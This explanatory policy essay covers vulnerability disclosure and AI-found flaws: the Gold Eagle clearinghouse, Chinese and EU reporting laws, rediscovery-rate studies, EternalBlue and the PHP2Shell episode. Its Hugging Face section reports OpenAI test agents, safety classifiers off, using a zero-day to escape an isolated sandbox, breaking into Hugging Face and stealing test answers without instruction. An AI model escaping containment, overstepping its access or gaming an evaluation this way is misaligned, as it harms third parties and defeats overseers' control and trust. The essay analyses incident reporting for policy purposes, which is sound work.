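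The result is Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) launched in July and said was already taking in reports. The reports arrive through VINCE, a platform that CERT/CC runs at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Gold Eagle removes duplicates and checks the reports, and CERT/CC then discloses the flaws to the makers in the usual way. The government also plans to look for flaws itself, and a senior official told CyberScoop that it would use models including Mythos.

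Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and the initiative can't make a company fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that at launch the administration had not specified which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data.

Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive a month later liked parts of the idea. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for disclosing and handling flaws, saw value in a body that checks findings before they reach overworked maintainers. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security company Chainguard, thought the government could help by telling people what to do about a flaw. The government also knows which industries foreign spies and criminals are targeting, so it can help developers choose what to patch first.

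They were less sure that Gold Eagle could do much of this. Moussouris said CERT/CC has too few analysts, so reports might wait weeks or months. Lorenc expected most finders to keep reporting to the maker first. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor objected to the whole arrangement because Congress had given the job to CISA, and the administration had then cut CISA's staff and frozen many of its partnerships. Moussouris thought the Treasury lacked the relationships that CISA and CERT/CC had built with researchers over decades.

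Her own article, Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, adds that a central office can't set one order of repairs that suits a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. It also warns that if unpatched flaws are collected in one place, a single break-in would give an attacker what they would otherwise have to steal from a thousand organisations. She has reason to worry about the government's security, because CISA had left the keys to some of its cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months.

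The order doesn't specify what the government may do with what it learns. It doesn't mention the equities process or bar the NSA, which helped set up the clearinghouse, from keeping or using flaws that come in through it. The section on early access to new models calls for limits on how the government uses a model during the 30 days, but it leaves those limits to agreements with developers and doesn't require agencies to tell makers about flaws they find while testing. Companies therefore have to trust the government on how it uses what it learns, though one sentence in the order could have settled this.

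### Laws that compel reports

China leaves companies less choice. Since 1 September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product has had to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, even if no patch exists and nobody has exploited the flaw. The same rules restrict publication before a patch is ready and forbid people who find flaws from sharing undisclosed ones with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

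The ministry soon showed that it expected companies to report flaws to it early. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud computing company privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain it. Log4j is a logging tool inside a great many other programs, and CISA and private companies later needed months to find and fix the affected software. Alibaba had followed ordinary coordinated disclosure, but in December the ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because Alibaba had not told the ministry promptly. It was debatable whether the 48-hour rule applied, since Apache, not Alibaba, makes Log4j, so other Chinese companies probably learned more about what the ministry expected from the penalty than from the text of the rule.

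There is better evidence of where the reports go than of how they are used. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced them from the ministry to other bodies, including an arm of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to greater use of zero-days by Chinese state hackers, but it inferred this from timing, and Chinese hackers were already becoming more skilled. No public evidence links a company's compulsory report of a particular flaw to a state attack. Still, intelligence officers have an obvious use for unpatched flaws, so foreign companies with Chinese offices have good reason to assume that the flaws they report will be used in attacks.

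The rule has also strengthened the argument for retention elsewhere. Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, describes another Atlantic Council study, which suggested that the United States must strengthen its exploit development to remain competitive. A government that fears falling behind is less willing to disclose the flaws it holds.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, requires much less. A manufacturer must report a flaw only once it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor is exploiting it. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The response team can delay passing on the details in exceptional cases,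 for instance while the manufacturer finishes a patch.

Requiring reports only once attacks begin delays them but makes them less tempting to spies. By then somebody else already has the flaw, so its value as a secret is falling, and the manufacturer is about to repair it. The Chinese rule also covers flaws that perhaps nobody else knows, which are the most useful to an intelligence agency. Still, more than 50 security experts warned the EU in 2023 that governments might misuse even reports of flaws already under attack, and asked for an explicit ban on using them for intelligence, surveillance or attack.

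| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Nothing (voluntary) | None | CERT/CC, with the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War |
| China's 2021 rules | Any flaw in a company's own product | 48 hours | Industry ministry, which shares reports with state security |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents | 24 hours for the first warning | National response team and ENISA |
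| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" at the largest AI developers | 15 days | State emergency office |

### The Hugging Face incident

SB 53 is a newer kind of law that requires AI developers to report incidents rather than flaws. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the researchers' advocacy group Disclose.io, counts four such state laws, in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed how much these laws can miss.

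*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) sets out what was publicly known about an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and carried out the whole attack. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack. For the test it had switched off its safety classifiers and confined the agents to an isolated environment with no internet access. The agents used a zero-day to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, apparently without any person telling them to.

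Arnold and Llerena doubt that OpenAI had a legal duty to report any of this. The laws in California, New York and Illinois use identical wording to define four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and the Hugging Face attack caused no such harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and it applies only if three conditions all hold.

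The agents may not have deceived OpenAI. They went around its restrictions and used stolen answers, but they may simply have used every means they had, and public accounts don't show whether they hid what they were doing. The incident probably did happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and had not planned an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that can break out of a sandbox and into another company is worrying, but most improvements in AI raise the possible damage to some degree, and stealing an answer sheet is far from causing mass casualties.

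Arnold and Llerena conclude that these laws have the order wrong. A company has to report an incident only once it knows that the incident involved deception or a higher risk of catastrophe, but the report is supposed to help officials find that out. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report anything unexpected that reveals advanced hacking or biological abilities or a security failure, even if nobody was hurt. A company could send a short notice first and the details once it had dealt with the emergency.

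OpenAI's voluntary disclosure is some evidence that the laws weren't needed, but it came five days after its victim had gone public. If the agents had escaped without touching anyone else's computers, no outsider could have revealed the incident first. Arnold and Llerena also list basic facts that were still missing, including how OpenAI detected the breach and how soon it told Hugging Face.

An incident report alone wouldn't have got the agents' zero-day fixed either, because someone would still have had to tell the maker of the flawed software. Even if the European rule had applied in July, it might not have covered the zero-day, because the Act's definition requires a malicious actor and a court could doubt that an AI agent cheating on a test is one.

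### When the recipient is also a hacker

The strongest reason to resist a central government decision is that companies may stop telling the government things. Suppose a company finds a flaw in a program it relies on and considers reporting it to a government office, which will either pass it to the maker or keep it for spying. With invented numbers, say that a repair is worth 1 to the company, and that the government's keeping the flaw costs the company 5, because using it may reveal it to criminals. Writing the report and taking the legal risk costs 0.2. If x is the chance that the government keeps the flaw, reporting is worthwhile when

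(1 − x) − 5x > 0.2

which means that x must be below about 13%. Complete legal protection would cut the 0.2 to zero and raise the limit only to about 17%.

A company knows which flaw it has found, so it should estimate x for that kind of flaw. An agency that discloses 90% of flaws has an x of 10% only on average. Suppose one flaw in ten is valuable to spies, and the government keeps half of those and 2% of the rest. Its overall disclosure rate is then 93%, higher than the NSA's, yet the company should report only the less valuable flaws and stay silent about the valuable ones, which are usually the most dangerous. A government that wants to know about the worst flaws has to make a credible promise about those in particular.

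Companies can avoid the office by reporting directly to the maker, as Lorenc expects most to do. That protects users, but it defeats the purpose of a body that sees both offence and defence. Shane Barney, a former chief information security officer at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that persuading industry to take part could be one of the clearinghouse's biggest challenges. Legal protection was also uncertain. On 3 September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, warned that the 2015 law shielding companies that share information about cyber threats was due to expire at the end of the month.

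The most effective safeguard is to send the report to the maker and the government at the same time. The maker's deadline then runs regardless of what the government wants, and a spy agency gains at most a few weeks. This would also have worked for Alibaba, which could have told Apache and the ministry on the same day. If the flaw is in an open-source project with no spare staff, the government could send a draft patch with the report, a much better use of its money than paying for a longer list of flaws.

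The office that receives reports should also have no offensive mission, and the law should forbid it from passing unpatched flaws to anyone who has one. Under CISA's template disclosure policy, federal agencies already promise to use researchers' reports only for defence. In the break-even rule, such a ban sets g to zero for reported flaws, and the threshold falls from 17.2% to 0.6% a year. The equities process would then cover only flaws the government finds with its own people and tools. Gold Eagle falls short of this separation because the Department of War, which oversees the NSA, helps manage it.

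Someone has to check that a ban is being followed. Britain has a partial example in the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees how GCHQ decides whether to disclose flaws. An American inspector with access to the clearinghouse's logs could compare the flaws that came in with those the NSA later used, and publish the number of matches. Some matches would be innocent, since the NSA might have found the same flaw independently, so the agency would need dated records of its own discoveries. Cryptographic commitments like those Anthropic publishes would provide these records without revealing the flaws.

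Storing less would reduce the harm from a break-in. An office that sets priorities needs to know which product has a flaw and how serious it is, but it rarely needs a working attack. It can delete most details once the maker confirms receipt.

These safeguards fit flaws better than dangerous capabilities. When the discovery is that a model can help a novice make a weapon, there may be no maker to notify. When the discovery is a model that hacks, a spy agency gains most from access to the model itself, which can keep finding new flaws for as long as the access lasts. A ban on using reported flaws doesn't prevent that. The agreements under the June order could, if they limited early access to testing and required every flaw found during the tests to be reported to the affected product's maker on a fixed schedule, without the equities board's exceptions.

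A duty to report can discourage companies from looking for dangerous capabilities, so Arnold and Llerena want the law to set minimum standards for risk assessments. They would let companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that the companies that search hardest aren't punished most. They also criticise state laws that stop officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models, because a state office in Illinois can do little about a threat to national security. Wider sharing makes a report more useful but gives more agencies a chance to exploit the capability it describes. The ban on offensive use would therefore have to apply to every agency that receives a copy, including federal ones.

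## How long a discovery stays secret

Every argument for holding a discovery assumes that nobody else will find or steal it for a while. Aitel and Tait thought an agency could count on years of secrecy, while people who favour prompt disclosure think the time is much shorter. Before 2017 there was little data, because the few estimates of rediscovery were by-products of research on other questions. That year two groups published measurements, and their yearly rediscovery rates differed by a factor of about two to four.

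### A private stock of exploits

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the American research organisation RAND, uses data on 207 exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw. A private group of exploit developers, called BUSBY in the study, collected them between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart thought the collection resembled what a capable government might hold, and they searched public sources to see what had happened to each flaw.

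Other people had found and published 75 of the flaws, and BUSBY had disclosed 8 itself. Another 66 were still secret, and 13 more were secret in products that nobody maintained. Programmers had removed 21 by accident when they rewrote the code. The status of the remaining 24 was uncertain.

A simple average of the 75 lifetimes would have been too low, because it would have left out the flaws that had survived longest. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, a method from medical research that allows for patients who are still alive when a study ends. They applied it to 127 exploits with usable dates. A quarter of the flaws became public within a year and a half, half within about five years, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The average was 6.9 years. They looked for features that predicted how long a flaw stayed secret, such as its type or whether the program's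 code was open, and found none, but with so few cases they could have missed a real difference.

They also estimated how much of a stock a holder loses if they review it at regular intervals and throw out whatever others have published. The median loss was 5.76% with yearly reviews and 0.87% with reviews every 90 days. Over the 14 years it was about 40%.

If a flaw faces the same risk every year, an average life of 6.9 years implies a rediscovery rate of about 14.5% a year, much higher than the 5.76% yearly loss. The survival analysis left out 58 flaws that were in unmaintained products, in rewritten code or of uncertain status, which probably explains part of the gap. If nobody had found any of those flaws, and BUSBY had held them as long as the others on average, the rate would be about 10%. The yearly losses also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, and because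 5.76% is their median, a few years with high losses hardly affect it. Those years matter to someone who plans to hold a flaw for many years, so 5.76% is probably too low for that purpose.

### Flaws that two people reported

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 public reports of mostly serious flaws in four open-source products. In 340 cases, or 12.7%, the flaw had at least two independent finders.

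| Software | Flaws | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of duplicate reports came within a month of the first report. After three months, other people had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, while the RAND figure for 90 days was under 1%.

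Herr and colleagues corrected these figures because their first version included some duplicate Chrome reports from Google's own testing system. The correction lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. Herr and colleagues also dropped a section that applied their rates to an estimate of the NSA's stock and suggested that rediscovered American secrets might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They were right to drop it, because nobody outside the government knows what the NSA holds.

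### Why the rates differ

The RAND study follows flaws that somebody was keeping secret and counts how many became public. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that somebody had already reported. They could see a second discovery only if that finder also reported it before the patch came out, since nobody gains much by reporting a flaw after that. Their count therefore stops after a few weeks or months, while a spy agency may hold a flaw for years, so their rediscovery rate is too low for a long-term holder. Poor records lower it further. For example, two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one.

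Other differences raise Herr and colleagues' rate relative to BUSBY's. Companies pay for reports of flaws in Chrome and Android, so many people search the same code, often with the same automated tools. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered when Google's testing system and an outsider both found it. They noted that criminals are more likely to find the same flaws when a tool is widely available. BUSBY's researchers were looking for flaws they could turn into dependable exploits, and Ablon and Bogart suggested that such people use different methods from those who report flaws publicly. About 60% of BUSBY's exploits were for closed-source software, which outsiders find harder to examine.

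Neither study measured how often a rival finds the same flaw and keeps quiet about it, which is what a government most wants to know. If Russia had found every flaw in BUSBY's collection and told nobody, the RAND rate would be the same. A 2017 leak of NSA tools provided rare evidence on this. Herr and colleagues noted that the leak included five serious flaws, and that somebody had already caught attackers using one of them. That is 20%, but the sample is only five flaws from a stock of unknown size.

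A laboratory that uses AI to search popular open-source code resembles the people in Herr and colleagues' records much more than it resembles BUSBY, so it should start from the higher rediscovery rates in those records.

### The same payoffs with different rates

The break-even rule shows how much this disagreement matters. In its invented starting case, disclosure is better once the rediscovery rate passes 6.1% a year, or 11.7% if the discoverer bears only half of the losses. The table below changes only the rate.

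| Source of the rate | Rate | Value of holding, all losses counted (disclosing is worth −2) | Value of holding, half the losses counted (disclosing is worth −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, yearly loss from the stock | 5.8% | −1.4 | 3.9 |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | −7.3 | −0.5 |
| Herr and colleagues, all four products | 12.7% | −8.7 | −1.5 |
| RAND, implied by the average life | 14.5% | −9.7 | −2.3 |
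| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | −12.6 | −4.4 |

When all losses are counted, holding is slightly better than disclosing at RAND's yearly rate, and disclosing is better at every other rate. A discoverer that bears only half of the losses would also hold a Chrome flaw. Both sides of the debate could therefore cite real data in 2017. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a review of the RAND report in Lawfare, argued that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, members of the equities process would rarely vote to disclose flaws from the NSA's stock, even if they acted in good faith.

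A secret can also stop being useful to its holder without any attacker gaining from it. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because programmers had changed the code, and that rediscovery was less common. Adding a 5% yearly chance of such a loss to the starting case raises the threshold only from 6.1% to 6.7%.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue, one of the most damaging secrets on the public record, did not come to light through rediscovery. It was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers, and it let an attacker take over a machine remotely without the user clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. That is not surprising at either of the RAND rates, since a flaw has about a 74% chance of going five years without rediscovery at 5.76%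 and about a 48% chance at 14.5%.

Then somebody stole it. A group that called itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the tools of the "Equation Group", the name that security companies use for hackers linked to the NSA, in the summer of 2016. According to the Post, the NSA told Microsoft about the Windows flaw after it learned of the theft. The rest happened quickly:

- On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch.
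- On 14 April, the date that CERT-EU (2019) gives, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue with other tools.
- On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world, first in Britain and Spain.
- On 27 June Russia's military released NotPetya, which used the same exploit.

Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) blamed both slow patching and the government's stockpiling of flaws. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to somebody stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The two attacks each caused billions of dollars in damage (Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked*, 2019), and very little of it fell on the agency that had kept the secret. NotPetya cost the shipping company Maersk $300 million, and the security firm ESET estimated that 80% of NotPetya's damage fell on Ukraine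 (Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018).

The NSA's warning to Microsoft helped, because without it the Shadow Brokers would have published the exploit before a patch existed. But the warning depended on the NSA learning of the theft before the thieves published, and a thief who wants to use an exploit has no reason to publish it.

Other thefts may have gone unnoticed for longer. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that a hacking group of that name, which researchers link to China, was using Equation Group tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked them. The group's versions differed from the leaked ones, so it probably got them some other way. Check Point Research's *The Story of Jian* describes the main theory, that the group captured an exploit from network traffic during an American attack and rebuilt it. The article also presents strong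 evidence that another Chinese group, APT31, had the actual files of a different Equation Group exploit. Using an exploit, unlike only storing it, therefore risks handing it to the target.

### Adding theft to the rule

The yearly chances of theft and capture add to the rediscovery rate. With RAND's rate of 5.76%, the starting case favours holding only if those two chances together stay below about 0.35% a year, or one theft or capture in nearly 300 years. No organisation with hundreds of staff can plausibly promise that.

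The true rate of theft is hard to estimate because successful spies keep their thefts secret. If the NSA and the CIA each held a large stock of exploits for ten years, the two leaks that Microsoft mentioned, one from each agency, give a crude estimate of 10% a year. Adding the RAND figure brings the total to 15.8%, which is well above both thresholds in the table but below 17.2%, the threshold for a government that gains three times as much from each secret as in the starting case. So even an agency prone to leaks may prefer to hold a flaw if it values the intelligence highly enough.

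Theft does more harm than its average yearly loss would imply, because a thief can take the whole stock. An agency with 50 flaws and a yearly rediscovery rate of 5.76% loses about three a year, and software makers can patch them one at a time. A 5% yearly chance of theft adds an average loss of 2.5 flaws a year, but in practice the agency loses none to theft for many years and then all 50 at once. Software makers would then have to write 50 patches at the same time, while attackers already had working exploits.

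An attacker could also steal a laboratory's list of unpatched flaws. Theft of the model's weights is a larger risk, because the attacker could then keep finding flaws that aren't on the list.

### What AI does to rediscovery

The 2017 studies cover a period when skilled people found flaws by hand or with simple automated tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws, and which types they find. Rates from 2002 to 2017 are therefore a weak guide to current rates.

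Rediscovery is likely to become more common because several laboratories now have strong models that learned from much of the same public code, and thousands of users can point the same model at the same program. A shared model removes much of the difference in method that Ablon and Bogart thought led private and public finders to different flaws. A flaw's long survival is also less reassuring than it used to be. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found had lasted 27 years, and anyone who had relied on that record to keep it secret would have lost the secret within weeks of the model's arrival.

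The most direct test so far came from Aisle, a security company. Within ten days of Anthropic's announcement, Aisle had reproduced many of the published Mythos findings with smaller, cheaper public models, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, a 17 April 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security. If public models can find the same flaws, attackers could have found them too, and Anthropic's private head start was worth less than it seemed.

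However, Aisle was checking flaws that Anthropic had already described. Someone who knows that a particular program contains a flaw has a much easier task than someone who has to search millions of lines of code, just as physicists had an easier task after the news of fission. Schneier and Lie also point out that models which detect nearly every real flaw tend to report convincing flaws in correct code. A weak model that flags almost everything will flag the right line, but its user still has to pick it out from the false alarms. Aisle's result is good evidence that a published finding spreads fast, but weaker evidence that others would have made the same discovery on their own.

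Other people had already reported some of the flaws that Anthropic's models found, so some rediscovery is certainly happening. Counting those duplicates and recording the dates of both reports would be the best available way to update Herr and colleagues' work.

### Could more discoveries mean less overlap?

Better tools might also make overlap rarer, because they make more flaws findable. Suppose two teams search independently and each finds 1,000 of 10,000 findable flaws at random. Each flaw that one team finds has a 10% chance of also being found by the other. If a better model makes 100,000 flaws findable and each team finds 5,000, that chance falls to 5%, although both teams find five times as many flaws. This would support Aitel and Tait's view that rivals hold separate stocks of flaws. Ablon and Bogart also thought that low overlap might mean that flaws are plentiful.

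The weak point of this argument is the word "random", because Herr and colleagues' records show that some flaws are much easier to find than others. If every Chrome flaw had been equally easy to find, about 6% of those rediscovered would have had two or more extra finders. The actual figure was about 20%. In Android it was about 30%, compared with an expected 12%. One flaw had 11 duplicate reports. People keep finding the same easy flaws, and two AI models searching the same code will probably start with them too. An average rediscovery rate therefore combines flaws that somebody else will find within weeks with flaws that may stay secret for years.

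How long a flaw stays secret also depends on the type of software. Schneier and Lie argue that language models work best on code that resembles their training data, such as major browsers, the Linux kernel and popular open-source projects. Separate searches should find the same flaws most often in that code. They expect models to do worse, without expert help, on industrial control systems, medical devices and the software of regional banks. An attacker who knows one of those fields well could use a model to find flaws that nobody else is looking for. Those flaws might stay secret for a long time, even after strong models are common.

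A laboratory can estimate the risk that others will find a particular flaw by testing whether public models can find it. It gives them the whole program, with no hint about where to look, and counts how often they report the flaw and how many false alarms they raise. If a public model finds the flaw in 5 runs out of 100, somebody else who makes 100 runs has more than a 99% chance of finding it, so the laboratory should disclose that flaw first. If thousands of runs don't find it, the laboratory has more time, at least until the next public model appears.

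Laboratories could measure the overlap between their whole collections with private set intersection, a technique that lets two parties learn which items they have in common without revealing the others. They would have to describe flaws in a standard way, for example by program, version and function, or the comparison would miss matches. The overlap with attackers is harder to measure, but Anthropic could use its dated commitments to do so. Whenever defenders catch attackers using a zero-day in software that Anthropic has searched, Anthropic could check whether it had already recorded the flaw. It could then publish the share of matches.

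### The life of a lead

A flaw stays secret until somebody else finds it, but a capability lead can end sooner. It ends when somebody else has a model that can find similar flaws, even if the two models have not yet found any of the same ones. Every flaw the discoverer still holds will then stay secret for less time than it otherwise would have.

Suppose a flaw has a rediscovery rate of 5.76% a year during its discoverer's seven-month lead, and 100% a year afterwards. Its chance of staying secret is about 64% for one year and 23% for two. If the lead lasted the full two years, the chances would be about 94% and 89%. A discoverer that judged its flaws by their first six months would greatly overestimate how long they stay secret.

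Estimates of the Mythos lead depend on who counts as catching up. By the time Schneier and Lie wrote their essay, OpenAI had also announced a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, that it considered too dangerous for general release, which suggests a close but not necessarily equal competitor. By late August, less than five months after the Mythos announcement, several developers had models with similar abilities. In April, IAPS estimated a lead of about seven months over Chinese developers, whose downloadable models matter more for criminals because no company can cut off a user. All these periods start from a public date, but Anthropic had the model before announcing it, so the lead was longer than the public could see.

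The break-even rule assumes that a lead ends at a random moment, but the best choice can change if the end date is fairly predictable. With an average lead of seven months and the starting payoffs, disclosing immediately is worth −2. Waiting one month lowers that to about −4.3, because a rival may catch up first. If the discoverer knew that the lead would last exactly seven months, it could use the discovery until just before the end and then disclose, which would be worth about −1.4. This calculation assumes that late disclosure does no more harm than early disclosure. If users need months to install repairs, the discoverer has to disclose that much sooner.

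Real leads fall somewhere between these cases. Rivals' models improve fairly steadily, which makes it easier to guess when a lead will end. But rivals also hide their strongest models, so a discoverer may not learn that its lead is over until somebody announces a competing model. A laboratory that plans to disclose on the last safe day is therefore likely to disclose too late.

Testers could measure a lead by running every new model, including downloadable ones, on a private set of unpublished software flaws. The lead would be the time between the discoverer's first result and a rival's first equal result. Anthropic's Firefox comparison is a useful template for such a test, but Mozilla had already fixed those flaws, and later models may have been trained on text about them. The testers would need new flaws each time and would have to report them to the software's makers as soon as the test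 was over.

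## Whether those who are warned can protect themselves in time

A discoverer who plans to disclose just before rivals catch up has to know how long others need to prepare. For a software flaw, that time is the fix window. A warning helps only those who finish preparing before attackers can use what it reveals, and attackers have become much faster.

### From report to installed patch

| Stage | What defenders do | What an attacker can learn |
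|---|---|---|
| Report | The finder tells the software's maker privately | Nothing, unless somebody leaks it |
| Triage | The maker checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is | Nothing, unless the discussion is public |
| Patch | Programmers write the repair | Where the flaw is, if an open-source project posts the repair before releasing it |
| Test | The maker and any partners look for mistakes and ways around the repair | Nothing directly, but more people now know the secret |
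| Release | The maker publishes the patch | Which lines changed, and so where the flaw was |
| Installation | Users update their machines | Which machines are still exposed |

Attackers usually learn most when a patch is released. Silvanovich (2026), of Google's Project Zero, explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI now helps them work backwards from a patch to an attack so quickly that zero is a reasonable, if imperfect, estimate of the delay. Healey wrote in July that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack had shrunk from about 10 months to three hours in five years, while organisations took 243 days on average to patch.

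Those figures compare the fastest attackers with the average organisation, and most flaws are never attacked. Still, 243 days is nearly four times the nine weeks that Landolt and colleagues allowed for installation, so the defender in their game probably does better than real defenders.

The table shows how the faster attacks change the share of machines still exposed when they begin. It assumes that half of the machines still unpatched install the repair each week or, in a much better organised world, each day.

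| Attacks begin | Half patched each week | Half patched each day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours after release | 99% | 92% |
| 4 days after release | 67% | 6% |
| 2 weeks after release | 25% | Almost none |
| 10 months after release | Almost none | Almost none |

Patching seven times faster helps enormously against an attacker who needs four days but very little against one who needs three hours. Against the faster attacker, users need protection before the patch comes out, such as a filter their hosting provider has already installed, or they have to disconnect for a while.

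Most flaws that AI finds in open-source software do not yet have a released fix. By early November, maintainers had patched about 12% of those that Anthropic reported to them. This is the best public figure for the share of AI-found flaws that get fixed, but it covers only one company's models.

### What Google counted

The broadest recent evidence on attacks is the September 2026 analysis by Google Threat Intelligence Group. Makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January and 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month from January through August, up from 10.5 a month in 2025.

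Google divided the exploited flaws into zero-days and *n-days*, which are flaws that attackers start using after the maker has disclosed and patched them. According to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, exploited zero-days rose from eight a month to 11. Subtracting these from the totals shows that exploited n-days nearly tripled, from about 2.5 a month in 2025 to seven in 2026. Google's analysts thought attackers might be using AI to study patches because that was easier than finding new flaws. This fits Silvanovich's view of patches, but the counts alone can't confirm it. In August zero-days jumped to 22, so the pattern may already be changing.

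The analysis also compared flaws that AI had probably found with the rest. Half of the AI-found flaws let an attacker run their own programs on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39% as low risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. About 3% of each group was rated above medium, so by these ratings AI has mostly been finding a smaller share of trivial flaws, not a larger share of the worst ones. The number of high-risk flaws still rose from 131 in January to 350 in August (Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*).

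Google warned that researchers tend to point AI agents at critical systems, which would make the flaws AI finds look more serious than those found by a broad search. It also said that public records undercount AI's discoveries, and that attacks on AI-found flaws were an early sign, not an established trend. Its one detailed case is a flaw that an AI agent from the company Hacktron found by itself in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week.

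The counts include only attacks that somebody noticed. They don't include how many machines each attack reached or how many users had patched by then, so they can't measure the fix window. They do show that attackers are selective. Google counted 141 exploited flaws by the end of August, and *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) gives a government count of more than 67,000 new flaws by late September, so attackers were known to have used roughly one in 500. A warning that helps an overworked administrator identify the flaws attackers are using is far more useful than another hundred reports.

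### PHP in October 2026

PHP is an open-source programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, either of which could let a stranger take control of a server.

PHP's developers could have fixed one of the flaws much earlier. Its history goes back to 2024, when PHP had its first outside security audit in several years (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Nobody knew then how to use the flaw to break into a server. Each possible fix risked breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The security team decided by consensus, feared choosing wrongly, and had few people who knew that part of the code well, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that supports the language,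 later called this "a structural failure".

AI then made the flaw dangerous. In 2026 the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to develop working attacks based on bugs that had seemed impossible to exploit (Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). Another security company, Wiz, independently found and reported both flaws. A project that dismisses a flaw as harmless therefore has to reassess it whenever a stronger model appears.

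The maintainers received Calif's work in August and spent about two months on the repairs. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections in advance. They planned to tell everyone on Thursday 22 October.

- On 17 October Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).
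- On 20 October an anonymous post, screenshots and a short video revealed the flaws, and the security company watchTowr confirmed that they were real. That evening a suspicious request reached decoy servers run by another company, OffSeq.
- On 21 October the PHP project released its patches, a day early. A different kind of attack reached the decoys a little over two hours later.
- By 22 October the decoys had recorded attempts from nine internet addresses, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). They can record an attack, but nobody can break into them.
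- By 26 October SC Media UK had reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but no mass exploitation.

Somebody had apparently tried an attack three days before the leak. Either an outsider had found the flaws independently, someone who knew about them had talked, or Amazon had misread a harmless request. OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That may have been true in August, but the defenders' lead was nearly gone by the time users could protect themselves.

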